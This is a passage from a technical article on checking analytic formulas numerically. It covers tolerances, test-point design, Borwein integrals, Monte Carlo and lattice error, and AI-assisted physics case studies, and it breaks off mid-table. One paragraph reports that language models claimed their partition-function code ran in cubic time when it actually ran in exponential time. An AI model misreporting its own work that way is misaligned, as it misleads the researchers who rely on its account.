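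Without any insight into the physics, an ordinary program can also produce rival formulas by flipping each sign, doubling each coefficient, changing each exponent by one, deleting each term and putting each factor inside an absolute value. The last change would have produced the mistaken 6j formula. But these changes cannot add a missing term, such as Ci(2πN) when the candidate is ½(γ + ln 2πN). When a missing term might become negligible at large values, the simplest remedy is to test the smallest values the problem allows.

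### Random and designed points

Random points can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it may take many of them. If a formula is wrong in a fraction f of the allowed region, k independent random points all miss the error with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. Suppose a program draws three large angular momenta uniformly, keeping only triples in which none exceeds the sum of the other two. The factor X is then negative about 19 percent of the time. Ten random triples would miss the mistake 12 percent of the time, and it takes 15 to bring this below 5 percent. If an error affects only 1 percent of the region, it takes 299. A single designed point would catch either error, but only if someone had anticipated that error.

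The way a program draws its random points also affects whether it catches an error. If it picks N uniformly from 1 to 1,000, only about 6 percent of the values, those below 63, expose the large-N form at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Ten draws miss it about half the time. If the program spreads the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 60 percent of them fall below 63, and ten draws miss it about once in ten thousand attempts.

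Evidence from programming favours designed tests over random ones. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) compared random inputs with tests from SAGA, a method that draws on human insights into a problem. Fifty SAGA tests detected about 94 percent of faulty programs, compared with about 83 percent for a hundred random inputs. The gap could be larger or smaller for formulas, depending on the error. Random points are good at catching a wrong coefficient in a smooth formula, because it makes the formula wrong almost everywhere, but they are much worse at catching an error confined to a small region.

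Random sampling is still useful despite the trouble that Woodward and colleagues had with unphysical inputs, because a program can discard invalid draws. In the angular-momentum example, about half of all triples break the rule. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses a separate validator to check that each input satisfies the problem's constraints, and it fixes the random seed so that anyone can reproduce the tests. *VeriContest* (2026) goes further and uses software to prove that its generator produces only valid inputs. It also combines random cases with cases aimed at particular mistakes. The same mixture suits formulas, because the designed points test a formula against known rivals and the random ones give some protection against others.

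### How many points a formula with several parameters needs

The number of test points needed depends on the form of the formula as well as the number of parameters. Suppose the answer has the form K a^p b^q c^r, where K is a constant. If K and the exponents could be any real numbers, there would be four unknowns, and for any three points, infinitely many wrong formulas would match all three. Four well-chosen points would determine K and the exponents.

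When the exponents are whole numbers, as they usually are, one point can be enough. At a = 7, b = 11 and c = 13, no two choices of exponents give the same value, because every whole number has only one factorization into primes. These values are better than 2, 3 and 5, since at a = 2 a missing factor of two in K could compensate for an extra power of a. The tolerance still matters, because bc = 143 and 3a² = 147 are less than 3 percent apart.

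Proving that a sum of terms is correct requires more test points. A general polynomial of degree four in three variables has 35 coefficients, so proving that two such polynomials are equal takes at least 35 exact agreements. But by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a single random point will probably expose a wrong polynomial if the arithmetic is exact.

The parameters should also vary together. Checkers often set them all to 1, then change one at a time while keeping the others at 1. This would not reveal a missing term proportional to (a − 1)(b − 1), because the term is zero at every point tested.

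A formula with absolute values, square roots or other sources of separate regions needs more test points, because agreement in one region is weak evidence of agreement in another. One factor that changes sign creates two regions, and three independent factors can create eight. Each region needs at least one test point away from the boundaries, where a factor is zero.

For a formula with three parameters and one factor that changes sign, a reasonable test set has about 20 points, all held out from the search for the formula. It includes two designed points on each side of the sign change, each with unequal parameter values, one point at the smallest allowed values, and about 15 random points. Quadrature can often compute that many reference values in seconds. If each value takes days of simulation, the checker may have to keep only the designed points, which makes the list of rival formulas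 more important.

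## Wrong formulas that agree within numerical tolerance

Moving a test point often exposes a wrong formula, but some wrong formulas stay within the tolerance at every point. If the tolerance is too small, though, numerical errors make correct formulas fail.

### Setting a tolerance

A correct formula rarely matches its reference value exactly, because the reference has some error and evaluating the formula adds rounding error. The tolerance has to exceed the sum of these errors, but any margin beyond that lets more wrong formulas pass. If quadrature gives the reference to within 10⁻⁹ and the formula's rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁵, then 2×10⁻⁹ is a sensible tolerance, whereas 10⁻³ leaves most of the reference's accuracy unused. With a Monte Carlo reference, the tolerance should be a multiple of the statistical error.

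An absolute tolerance can accept wrong formulas when the values are very small and can also reject correct ones when the values are very large. Near 10¹¹, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 1.5×10⁻⁵ apart, so rounding alone can make a correct formula fail the 10⁻⁶ tolerance that Woodward and colleagues used.

A relative tolerance handles both cases but breaks down when the true value is zero, so a common solution is to combine the two:

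|F − R| ≤ a + r|R|

Here a is an absolute tolerance and r is a relative one. With a = 10⁻¹² and r = 10⁻⁹, the relative part is larger when |R| is above 10⁻³, and the absolute part is larger below that. Still, a has to be well below any nonzero value that matters. The binding energy of hydrogen in joules is about 2×10⁻¹⁸, so a = 10⁻¹² would accept zero for it. Switching to units in which the energy is close to 1 solves this.

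### A small wrong term beneath a large right one

A relative tolerance can also miss a large error in a small term. In units where a particle's rest energy is 1, its total energy is √(1 + p²), where p is its momentum divided by the product of its mass and the speed of light. At p = 0.01, when the particle moves at about one percent of light speed, the total is about 1.00005, of which 0.00005 is kinetic energy. A formula that doubled the kinetic energy would give 1.0001, a relative error of about 5×10⁻⁵, and would pass at a tolerance of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

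If a term makes up a fraction s of the total and has a relative error e, the total has a relative error of s × e. Detecting a one percent error in the kinetic energy therefore requires a tolerance below 5×10⁻⁷ and a reference at least that accurate.

Comparing the kinetic energies directly would show the doubling as a 100 percent error. But subtracting 1 from a reference value known to only four decimals doesn't recover the kinetic energy, so the reference program should compute it directly if possible. Another option is to choose a point where the kinetic energy is not small. At p = 1, doubling it makes the total energy 29 percent too large.

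### The Borwein integrals

Sometimes a formula is so nearly right that no test point makes its error large. Borwein and Borwein (2001) studied integrals of products of the function sinc x = (sin x)/x, which equals 1 at x = 0. The sequence begins

∫₀^∞ sinc(x) dx = π/2

∫₀^∞ sinc(x) sinc(x/3) dx = π/2

∫₀^∞ sinc(x) sinc(x/3) sinc(x/5) dx = π/2

and the value stays at exactly π/2 up to and including the factor sinc(x/13). With sinc(x/15) added, the integral falls short of π/2 by about 2.3×10⁻¹¹. When a researcher came across this result in a computer algebra package, both he and the software vendor concluded that the package had a bug, according to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2006), in *Ten Problems in Experimental Mathematics*. The package was right. Someone who guessed π/2 from the first seven integrals and tested the eighth with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would have wrongly confirmed the guess.

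To see why the pattern breaks, draw a random number between −1/3 and 1/3, another between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, one for each factor after the first. Then add them up. Bailey and colleagues express the integral as π/2 times a ratio of two volumes, and this ratio is the probability that the random sum lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible sum is the sum of the reciprocals:

1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 ≈ 0.955

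1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 + 1/15 ≈ 1.022

Up to 1/13, the random sum can never leave the range, so the probability is exactly 1. With 1/15 included it can, but only if all seven numbers land very close to their limits on the same side. The possible draws fill a seven-dimensional box, and those with a sum outside the range fill two small opposite corners. Dividing the volume of the corners by that of the box gives the probability of leaving the range:

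0.0218⁷ / (2⁶ · 7! · 1/3 · 1/5 · … · 1/15) ≈ 1.47×10⁻¹¹

This is the integral's relative shortfall, and multiplying it by π/2 gives the absolute shortfall, 2.3×10⁻¹¹. A program that drew the seven numbers at random would get a sum outside the range about once in 68 billion tries.

The shortfall grows as more factors enter the product:

| Last factor | Sum of reciprocals | Relative shortfall from π/2 |
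|---|---|---|
| sinc(x/13) | 0.955 | 0 |
| sinc(x/15) | 1.022 | 1.5×10⁻¹¹ |
| sinc(x/17) | 1.081 | 1.2×10⁻⁸ |
| sinc(x/19) | 1.133 | 9.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Infinitely many factors | infinite | 2.2×10⁻⁵ |

The error levels off because the later random numbers are too small to change the sum much. The formula "always π/2" is wrong from the eighth integral onwards, but it passes a check at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for any number of factors. A numerical check can expose the error only if it uses a smaller tolerance and a reference value accurate enough to support it.

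### Forty-one matching decimals

Even a very small tolerance can be too large. Schmid (2014), in *Two curious integrals and a graphic proof*, shows that with an extra factor of 2 cos x, the Borwein integrals equal π/2 until the sum of reciprocals passes 2, instead of 1. This happens at the factor sinc(x/113), so the first 56 integrals equal π/2. The next one falls short by only 2.3×10⁻¹³⁸, according to Baez (2023) in *A Curious Integral*. Almkvist and Gustavsson (2014) report in *More remarkable sinc integrals and sums* that with 2 cos x + 2 cos 3x as the extra factor, the first 3,091 integrals equal π/2 and later ones are smaller.

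A related integral has an infinite product of cosines:

∫₀^∞ cos(2x) cos(x) cos(x/2) cos(x/3) … dx

Bernard Mares proposed it at the age of 17. Its value and π/8 are

0.39269908169872415480783042290993786052464543…

0.39269908169872415480783042290993786052464617…

The first 41 decimals agree and the 42nd differs, a gap of 7.4×10⁻⁴³, so π/8 would pass even a check to thirty digits. Bailey and colleagues note that the Inverse Symbolic Calculator, a program that finds possible formulas for numbers, also suggests π/8. Nobody seems to know a true closed form, according to MathWorld's *Infinite Cosine Product Integral*.

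Baez explains that the product of cosines can be rewritten as a product of sinc functions, which makes the integral a quarter of Schmid's 2 cos x integral with infinitely many factors. It therefore equals π/8 times the probability that the random sum stays between −2 and 2. The sum can leave that range because the reciprocals of the odd numbers add up to infinity, but the probability that it does is only about 1.9×10⁻⁴². The integral matches π/8 to 41 decimals because this probability is so small, not because of a one-in-10⁴¹ coincidence.

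A match to a few digits can also be the first sign of a true identity. In 1993 an undergraduate, Enrico Au-Yeung, noticed that the infinite sum

Σ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)² / k²

seemed to equal 17π⁴/360, based on five or six digits. Jonathan Borwein suspected a coincidence and computed the sum more precisely, but the agreement held to more than thirty digits. The identity turned out to follow from a result that De Doelder had proved in 1991. At thirty digits, this true identity and the false one for π/8 both pass, and it takes a proof to tell them apart.

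### Correct formulas that look wrong

The kinetic energy of the particle in the earlier example is √(1 + p²) − 1, and computing it this way causes cancellation error at low speeds. At p = 10⁻⁷ the correct value is 5.000×10⁻¹⁵, but a double-precision program returns 4.885×10⁻¹⁵, which is 2.3 percent too low. The square root is about 1.000000000000005, so subtracting 1 leaves only the last couple of stored digits to represent the kinetic energy. A check with a one percent tolerance would reject this formula, even though it is exact.

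The same quantity can also be written as p²/(√(1 + p²) + 1). This version has no subtraction and gives 5.000×10⁻¹⁵ in double precision.

A subtraction loses about as many digits as there are powers of ten in the ratio of the larger number to the result. Here that ratio is 1/(5×10⁻¹⁵) = 2×10¹⁴, so about 14 of the 16 digits are lost.

The loss can be far greater. To compute the cosine-product integral to 120 digits, Bailey and colleagues needed the differences between certain infinite sums and their initial terms. In the most extreme case, they subtracted the first 256 terms of 1 + 1/2⁶⁰⁰ + 1/3⁶⁰⁰ + … from the whole sum. Both numbers are very close to 1 and differ by only about 10⁻¹⁴⁴⁶, so the subtraction would give zero in double precision. Getting 120 correct digits of the difference takes more than 1,560 digits in the calculation, and the program used 1,600.

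Reference programs can also print more digits than they have computed correctly. Bailey and colleagues used the computer algebra system Maple to evaluate a fourfold sum by solving a set of differential equations. Maple printed 42 decimals, of which 13 were right. The exact answer is 2π⁸/10!, but a check against Maple's output with a tolerance of 10⁻²⁰ would have rejected it.

### Telling numerical error from a wrong formula

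When the two values disagree, the checker should first rule out rounding by repeating the calculation with more digits and changing nothing else. With 32 digits instead of 16, the kinetic energy changes from 4.885×10⁻¹⁵ to 5.000×10⁻¹⁵. Every number in the program needs the higher precision, because a 0.1 stored in double precision remains 0.1000000000000000055… however many digits the program keeps afterwards.

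Higher precision does not reduce truncation error, so the next step is to increase the resolution of the reference. The following table shows the effect for the coin integral with eight heads in ten tosses. It gives the relative difference between the quadrature result and each of two candidate values, the correct 1/495 and an incorrect 1/496.

| Strips | 1/495 (correct) | 1/496 (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
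| 10 | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 0.020% | 0.18% |
| 40 | 0.0013% | 0.20% |

With ten strips, the numerical result is closer to the wrong value, 1/496, than to the right one, 1/495. As the number of strips increases, the difference for 1/495 shrinks toward zero, while the difference for 1/496 settles at 0.20 percent. If a difference remains however many digits or points are used, the formula and the reference program are computing different quantities.

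The same test is useful when a check passes. If a checker compared π/2 with the eighth Borwein integral at increasing resolution, the difference would shrink to 2.3×10⁻¹¹ and then stop shrinking. With a correct formula, it would keep shrinking for as long as the computer could handle the higher resolution.

*High-Precision Numerical Integration* (Bailey and Borwein, 2009) describes programs that repeat the quadrature with about twice as many points each time and stop when two consecutive results agree or the estimated error is small enough. With the paper's methods, each doubling of the points usually doubles the number of correct digits. Two results can still agree and be wrong, for instance if both sets of points miss the same narrow spike.

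When the answer is a series in powers of some parameter, the checker can compare the coefficient of each power separately. This can show where a remaining difference comes from, and it prevents a large coefficient from hiding an error in a small one.

Like ball arithmetic, interval arithmetic gives a proven error bound, but it stores the two ends of each interval instead of a midpoint and a radius. At each step it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. In double precision, √(1 + p²) − 1 at p = 10⁻⁷ becomes an interval from about 4.885×10⁻¹⁵ to 5.107×10⁻¹⁵. The correct value lies inside, so the formula passes the check, and the width of the interval shows that digits were lost. With 32 digits the interval is much narrower.

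The formula and the reference are provably different if their intervals do not overlap, but they may still differ by a small amount if the intervals do overlap. Bailey and Borwein proved that an integral from hyperbolic geometry agrees with an infinite series to within 3.82×10⁻⁴⁹. They also found that the two agreed to 19,995 digits, though without a proven error bound. Neither result proves that the integral and the series are equal. They later learned that Don Zagier had proved an equivalent identity in 1986.

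Intervals can also become too wide to be useful. If x lies between 1 and 2, plain interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. Schwartz reports that interval arithmetic gave unusably wide bounds on a likelihood in a statistical application. His toolkit now has a special routine for large products in which the same parameter appears in every factor.

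### SubTropica's default check

STVerify is a recent example of a built-in check. It is part of SubTropica, a Mathematica package that finds closed forms for Feynman integrals and similar integrals (Giroux, Mizera and Salvatori, *SubTropica*, 2026). Claude assisted at every stage of the package's development, including numerical verification. SubTropica gives its answers as series in powers of ε, a small parameter that measures how far the dimension of spacetime is from four. Negative powers of ε appear when the integral diverges in four dimensions.

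STVerify picks values for the masses and momenta in the Euclidean region, where Feynman integrals are easiest to compute. It evaluates the closed form there, computes the integral numerically with a separate program (pySecDec by default), and compares the coefficients of each power of ε. By default, it tests one point and accepts a relative error of up to 10⁻³ in each coefficient. The target accuracy of the numerical integration is 10⁻⁴, a tenth of that tolerance.

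These settings are good enough to catch a wrong overall sign, an error of a factor of two, or a missing term that is large at the chosen point. They would also catch a known failure of SubTropica's integration engine. If a user calls the engine directly and integrates the variables in an unsuitable order, it can return 0 for an integral whose value is π²/4. The engine gives a warning by default, but users can turn the warning off. SubTropica's main routine avoids the problem by finding a valid order first.

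Comparing coefficients separately makes the check much stronger than comparing totals. For one integral in the paper, the numerical result is

0.3333/ε³ + 4.155/ε² + 32.36/ε + 183.7

At ε = 0.01 these terms add up to about 378,270. Leaving out the 183.7 term would change the total by 0.05 percent, which is within the tolerance of 10⁻³. In the separate comparison, the missing coefficient is a 100 percent error.

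Small errors within a coefficient can still pass a numerical check. A relative tolerance of 10⁻³ on 183.7 allows an error of 0.18, so a closed form missing a term of π²/60, about 0.16, would pass. So would a formula with an error in a term that is small at the chosen point but large elsewhere. At the same tolerance, π/2 would pass as the value of every Borwein integral.

The check also provides little evidence about values outside the Euclidean region, although real collisions take place there. Suppose a formula contains ln|s| where it should contain ln(−s), with s a squared energy. The two are identical when s is negative, as it is in the Euclidean region, but for positive s the correct logarithm has an imaginary part that ln|s| lacks. Testing more Euclidean points would not reveal this mistake. Certain highly non-planar diagrams cause a different problem, because their integrals can have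 extra negative powers of ε that SubTropica's method doesn't detect. Giroux and colleagues warn that pySecDec and FIESTA, another program that STVerify can use, share this limitation, so the check could pass an incorrect result.

Users can make the check stricter by checking more points, supplying their own values for the masses and momenta, or lowering the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ also requires more accurate numerical integration, which takes more computing time. Otherwise correct results would fail, because the reference would still be accurate only to about 10⁻⁴. STVerify can also use AMFlow, which computes Feynman integrals from differential equations. Schwartz uses an extended version of AMFlow to get hundreds of digits.

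## Monte Carlo and lattice calculations as the reference

For many quantities in physics, the only reference is a Monte Carlo estimate or a calculation on a finite lattice. The error bar on a Monte Carlo estimate shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. A lattice calculation describes a system of limited size, often with a grid in place of continuous space, so its result can differ from a correct formula even if the program has no bugs.

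### How many samples a check needs

Suppose each random sample has the true value R as its mean and s|R| as its standard deviation, so that s is the relative spread of one sample. The average of n independent samples then has a standard error of s|R|/√n. A formula with a relative error δ is off by δ|R|, which is δ√n/s standard errors. Setting this equal to k and solving for n gives

n = (k s/δ)²

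With s = 1 and k = 5, detecting a 1 percent error takes 250,000 samples, and detecting a 0.01 percent error takes 2.5 billion.

Chance shifts the observed mismatch by about one standard error, so k, the formula's true error measured in standard errors, should be larger than the threshold for rejecting a formula. If the threshold is three standard errors, a wrong formula passes about 2 percent of the time when the sample is large enough for k = 5, and half the time when it is only large enough for k = 3.

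The spread s varies widely between problems. For the coin integral with eight heads in ten tosses, it is about 1.2. When the program estimates a probability p by counting how often an event happens, s = √((1 − p)/p). In *Phasing out Monte Carlo*, Osan (2026) derives such a probability for a quality-control rule that accepts or rejects a batch based on the mean and spread of a few measurements. For three uniformly distributed measurements, the chance of acceptance is 6 + 18 ln(3/4), or about 0.8217. Here s is about 0.47, so 5.4 million simulated batches would be enough to detect an error of 0.1 percent. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, s is about 1,000, and detecting even a 1 percent error takes 250 billion samples.

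Cancellation also makes s large. If every sample is +1 or −1 and the average is 0.01, then s is about 100, and detecting a 1 percent error takes 2.5 billion samples. Programs can often reduce s by sampling more often where the integrand is large and giving those samples less weight. Halving s cuts the required number of samples to a quarter.

### Agreement within a wide error bar

A result may be "consistent within errors" only because the error bar is wide. A formula that is 3 percent too high or too low is consistent with a reference that has a 5 percent error bar. A more informative report would also give the smallest error the check could have detected, which is k times the relative error bar, where k is the number of error bars that counts as a disagreement.

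*Explicit upper bounds on the threshold of one-dimensional long-range percolation* (2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation to check its formula for an average over pairs of random paths. The formula gives 1.1260, while 300,000 simulated pairs gave 1.1247 ± 0.0006, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. The simulation followed each path only up to site two million, which lowers its result by about 0.0005. Correcting for this reduces the difference to 1.3 standard errors, so the simulation is consistent with the formula.

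This check could detect an error of about 0.27 percent at five standard errors. The fraction 9/8, or 1.1250, would also pass, and it fits the simulation better than the paper's formula does, although there is no reason to expect it. Collecting a hundred times as many pairs would shrink the error bar to 0.00006 and rule out 9/8. But cutting off the paths would then shift the result by about eight standard errors, so the correct formula would also fail unless the program followed the paths further.

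Sometimes a simulation disagrees with a correct formula because the numerical estimates are wrong. In *Exact and Asymptotic Analysis of Greedy Online Facility Assignment on Cycle Metrics*, Rahat, Riad and Hasan (2026) study a ring of facilities that each serve one customer, where every new customer goes to the nearest free facility. Their exact formula for the expected total distance gives 71/32 for four facilities, the same value as in their earlier study. The new paper also corrects the earlier numerical estimates for large rings, whose errors could not be seen from the agreement at four facilities.

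### Comparing a whole distribution

Many checks compare a formula with a histogram, as Schwartz's collision project did with EVENT2. The usual measure of the overall mismatch is chi-squared:

χ² = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Fᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here Rᵢ is the simulated value in bin i, Fᵢ is the formula's prediction and σᵢ is the standard error. If the formula is right and the errors are independent and roughly normal, χ² has mean m, the number of bins, and standard deviation √(2m).

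With 50 bins, a correct formula has a 90 percent chance of missing at least one by more than two standard errors, so one such miss is weak evidence against it. If a formula is wrong by one standard error in every bin, no single bin would be strong evidence against it, but χ² would average 100 instead of 50. A correct formula produces a χ² of 100 or more only about four times in 100,000.

Chi-squared does not depend on the sign of each mismatch. If all 50 bins are off in the same direction by about one error bar, and the error bars are equal, the sum over all bins is off by about seven standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a discrepancy than χ² gives. That evidence disappears if the checker first rescales the formula to match the area of the histogram. Rescaling is reasonable when only the shape matters, but it also hides an overall factor of 2 error in the formula.

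The formula for χ² above assumes that the errors in different bins are independent, which is often false. In a cumulative plot, for example, every bin includes the samples from earlier bins. Suppose two bins have equal error bars and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If the analytic formula is one standard error too high in one bin and one too low in the other, the simple χ² is 2, which is unremarkable. With the correlation included, χ² is 20, and a correct formula would reach that only about once in 22,000 tries. The general version of χ² replaces the separate error bars with a covariance matrix, which records how the errors vary together. Estimating that matrix for 50 bins takes more than 50 independent runs, because an estimate from fewer has no inverse, which χ² requires.

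Each bin of a raw histogram holds a count, but a formula usually gives a density, so the program has to divide each count by the total number of samples and by the bin width. With logarithmic bins, dividing by the width in ln x instead of x multiplies the result by roughly x, so the mismatch changes from bin to bin.

A bin also records an average over its width. For the density e⁻ˣ and bins of width 0.5, the value at the centre of each bin is 1 percent below the bin's average, while the value at the left edge is 27 percent above it. The 1 percent error from using the centre is harmless when the error bars are 5 percent, but when they are 0.1 percent it puts every bin off by about ten standard errors. Integrating the formula over each bin removes this error.

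### Samples that depend on one another

Simulations of many interacting particles or spins usually generate each configuration by slightly changing the previous one, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Successive samples are correlated, so a million steps contain less information than a million independent draws.

The dog-and-flea model is a simple example. N fleas live on two dogs, and at each step a random flea jumps to the other dog. The number of fleas on the first dog changes by only one per step, and its correlation with the number t steps later is ρ(t) = (1 − 2/N)ᵗ. The integrated autocorrelation time adds up these correlations:

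τ = ½ + ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …

The factor ½ is a convention, as *Multi-Grid Monte Carlo via XY Embedding I* points out. With it, the standard error of an average over a long run is √(2τ) times what it would be for independent samples. For the fleas, 2τ = N − 1, so with 50 fleas the simple error bar is seven times too small, and a million jumps are equivalent to only about 20,000 independent samples. If a correct formula differed from the simulated average by one true standard error, the difference would therefore appear to be seven standard errors.

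One remedy is to measure less often. *Estimating errors reliably in Monte Carlo simulations of the Ehrenfest model* (2009) uses the flea model to show that the simple error estimate fails when the program measures after every jump. With 99 jumps between measurements and 10,000 measurements, the simulation agreed with the exact distribution. But the paper notes that without further analysis, nobody could know whether 99 jumps were enough or far more than necessary. Wolff's *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* instead estimates the autocorrelation from the data and uses it to correct the error bar. The sample-size formula becomes n = 2τ(ks/δ)², so with an autocorrelation time of τ = 50, detecting a 1 percent error takes 25 million steps instead of 250,000.

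The estimate of τ also has an error. In *A Monte Carlo analysis of the phase transitions*, a study of a two-dimensional magnet, the estimate was 104 ± 5 after one million steps, 112 ± 2 after ten million and 116.2 ± 0.8 after fifty million. The stated errors were too small, so the study switched to comparing several simulations with different starting configurations. Using 104 instead of 116 would make an error bar only about 5 percent too small, but the underestimate can be much larger if the run is too short to reveal the slowest changes in the system. *pyerrors* (2022), which describes a package for analysing such data, warns about this danger. Autocorrelation times also increase with system size, according to *Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods* (2009), so each step on a larger lattice takes more computation and provides less new information.

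### Finite size in the Ising chain

A formula for an infinite system can disagree with an exact calculation for a finite one. The Ising chain is a row of spins, each +1 or −1. Each pair of neighbours adds −J to the energy if they are equal and +J if they are opposite. The chain's partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations, where E is a configuration's energy and T is the temperature in energy units. Most of the chain's thermal properties can be calculated from Z.

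For a ring of L spins, with the last one next to the first, the exact result is

Z = (2 cosh(J/T))ᴸ + (2 sinh(J/T))ᴸ

As L grows, the second term becomes negligible, and ln Z per site approaches ln(2 cosh(J/T)), which is 1.1269 at J/T = 1. A ten-site ring gives 1.1333, which is higher by 0.0064, or 0.56 percent. An open chain, with no bond between the last spin and the first, behaves differently:

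| Sites | Ring, relative to infinite chain | Open chain, relative to infinite chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.56% | −3.8% |
| 20 | +0.019% | −1.9% |
| 40 | +0.00004% | −0.96% |

The ring's excess vanishes exponentially with length. The open chain's shortfall only halves each time the length doubles, because the missing bond lowers ln Z by the same amount at every length.

On the ten-site ring, a check with a tolerance of 0.5 percent rejects the correct infinite-chain formula and can accept a wrong one. When J/T is large, ln(2 cosh(J/T)) is close to J/T + e^(−2J/T). If a model presented this approximation as exact, its value at J/T = 1 would be 1.1353, which is within 0.18 percent of the ring's value and would pass. On a 20-site ring, the correct formula is off by 0.019 percent and passes, while the approximation is off by 0.73 percent and fails. More Monte Carlo samples on the ten-site ring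 would not help, because the statistical error bar does not include finite-size error.

The lattice size needed depends on the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. At J/T = 1 this length is 3.7 sites, so 20 sites are plenty. At J/T = 3 it is about 200 sites, and a 20-site ring is off by 1.1 percent. A test point where a wrong formula is easy to detect may therefore need a much larger lattice.

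The best solution is a formula for finite L, if one exists. For the ten-site ring, a program can sum over all 1,024 configurations, and the total should match the formula for Z above to within rounding error.

### Lattice spacing and extrapolation

Lattice gauge theory, the standard numerical method for the strong nuclear force, replaces spacetime with a grid of points. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026) lists three sources of error in such calculations: the grid spacing, the finite volume and the limited number of samples. Researchers estimate the effects of spacing and volume by repeating the calculation at several values of each and extrapolating.

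For example, a quantum particle on a spring has a mean squared position of exactly 0.5 in its ground state, in units where ħ, the particle's mass and the spring's frequency are all 1. The standard calculation with time steps of size a gives 0.5/√(1 + a²/4) instead. That is 0.4851 for a = 0.5 and 0.4961 for a = 0.25, or 3.0 and 0.8 percent too low. For small a, the error is nearly proportional to a², so halving a divides it by about four. Subtracting the first result from four times the second and dividing by three therefore cancels most of the error and gives 0.4998, only 0.03 percent too low.

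Extrapolation increases the statistical error by a factor of 1.4 if both results have independent errors of the same size. The extrapolation also requires the right power of a. If the true error were proportional to a rather than a², the same combination would leave a third of the error at a = 0.5, and a correct formula might fail the check.

Running the calculation at two lattice sizes is useful even without extrapolation. *Chemical Potential and Analytic Continuation for Non-Hermitian Lattice Fermions* (2026) compares an exact solution with simulations on lattices of 16 and 32 sites. The results at both sizes agree with the solution, and the paper concludes that these lattices are large enough for the behaviour it examines.

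Language models now write some of these reference programs. *LQCDMaster* (2026) describes an agent that writes lattice code for the strong force and that reproduced expert results at machine precision on 63 of 70 tasks. In an example from *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026), one model-written simulation of trapped electrons had not converged, and another used the wrong trap depth. The paper's own system raised the number of simulation sweeps from 40 to 80 and checked that the energy had settled. This test can expose the first fault but not the second, because a simulation with the wrong trap depth can still converge.

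### Potts chains solved with a language model

The Potts model extends the Ising model to spins with q possible values. In *Exact Solution of the Frustrated Potts Model with Next-Nearest-Neighbor Interactions*, Yin (2025) solved an infinite chain in which equal neighbours lower the energy by J₁ and equal next-nearest neighbours lower it by J₂. The reference calculation used the transfer matrix, a q² × q² matrix whose largest eigenvalue λ gives ln Z per spin as ln λ. It describes the infinite chain directly, so it has rounding error but no sampling or finite-size error.

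OpenAI's o3-mini-high reduced the 9 × 9 matrix for q = 3 to a 2 × 2 matrix, although Yin had to correct several mistakes along the way, including six matrix entries. The model could not extend the solution to other values of q. Yin did so by noticing that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a part of the problem that treats all q values alike. With x = e^(J₂/T) and y = e^(J₁/2T), the result is

λ = (u + v)/2 + √(((u − v)/2)² + w²)

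where u = xy², v = x + q − 2 and w = y√(q − 1). Yin verified it against numerical eigenvalues of the full matrix for sizes up to 1,024 × 1,024, which corresponds to q = 32. He also used the formula at q = 10⁶, where the matrix would have a trillion rows, so the result there depends on the symmetry argument. The eigenvalue check would not have exposed the six wrong entries if both the formula and the numbers had come from the faulty matrix.

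The follow-up, *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026), used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. It proves that a broad class of open chains with next-nearest-neighbour interactions is equivalent to chains with only nearest-neighbour interactions and a field acting on each spin. Without being asked, the model tested an early version of this claim on the clock model, a relative of the Potts model. It compared the largest eigenvalues of the q² × q² and q × q transfer matrices across several q values, temperatures and kinds of interaction. The eigenvalues agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the limit of double precision.

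Yin cautions that the equivalence need not hold for finite rings. For example, in the Ising case with J₁ = 0 and J₂/T = 1, a six-site ring splits into two triangles, and its ln Z per site is 8 percent higher than that of the corresponding simpler ring. Someone who tested the theorem on small rings would wrongly conclude that it was false. On open chains of the same length, the two sides agree exactly.

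The theorem also gives a closed form for open Potts chains of any length. For three spins with q = 3 and J₁ = J₂ = T, the result is Z = 3(e³ + 6e + 2), or about 115.19, which matches the sum over all 27 configurations. For ten spins, ln Z per spin is still 7.9 percent below the infinite-chain value. The 2025 formula, which is correct for the infinite chain, would therefore disagree with a calculation for a ten-spin open chain.

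Checks on small lattices can also miss false claims about a solution's running time. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, had language models write code for the partition functions of six Ising-type systems and compared the output with direct sums for up to 16 spins. All eight model configurations eventually passed every comparison at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶. But some of the code ran in exponential time, although the models claimed that its running time grew as the cube of the number of spins. The comparisons didn't reveal this because the computed values were correct, and 16 spins have only 65,536 states, so even exponential-time code finishes quickly.

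## Evaluating each line of a derivation to find the error

When a formula fails its numerical check, a program can often find the faulty step just by evaluating each line of the derivation at the same parameter values. If every line should equal the same quantity, the error is in the step where the number changes.

### The procedure

The checker picks a value for each free parameter, avoiding special values such as 0 and 1. The program evaluates both sides of each equation at those values, using quadrature for any integral, and reports the first equation whose two sides differ by more than the tolerance. Many derivations are a chain, A = B = C = D, and the program treats each neighbouring pair as an equation. Comparing every line with the first would be less informative, because after one mistake all the later lines are wrong, including those that follow correctly from the mistaken one.

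For example, integrating by parts twice gives

J(a) = ∫₀¹ x² e^(−ax) dx = 2/a³ − e^(−a)(1/a + 2/a² + 2/a³)

The derivation below contains a deliberate slip. When it multiplies out the square bracket in line 4, it writes 2/a instead of 2/a².

| Line | Expression | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∫₀¹ x² e^(−ax) dx | 0.1606 | 0.0808 |
| 2 | −e^(−a)/a + (2/a) ∫₀¹ x e^(−ax) dx | 0.1606 | 0.0808 |
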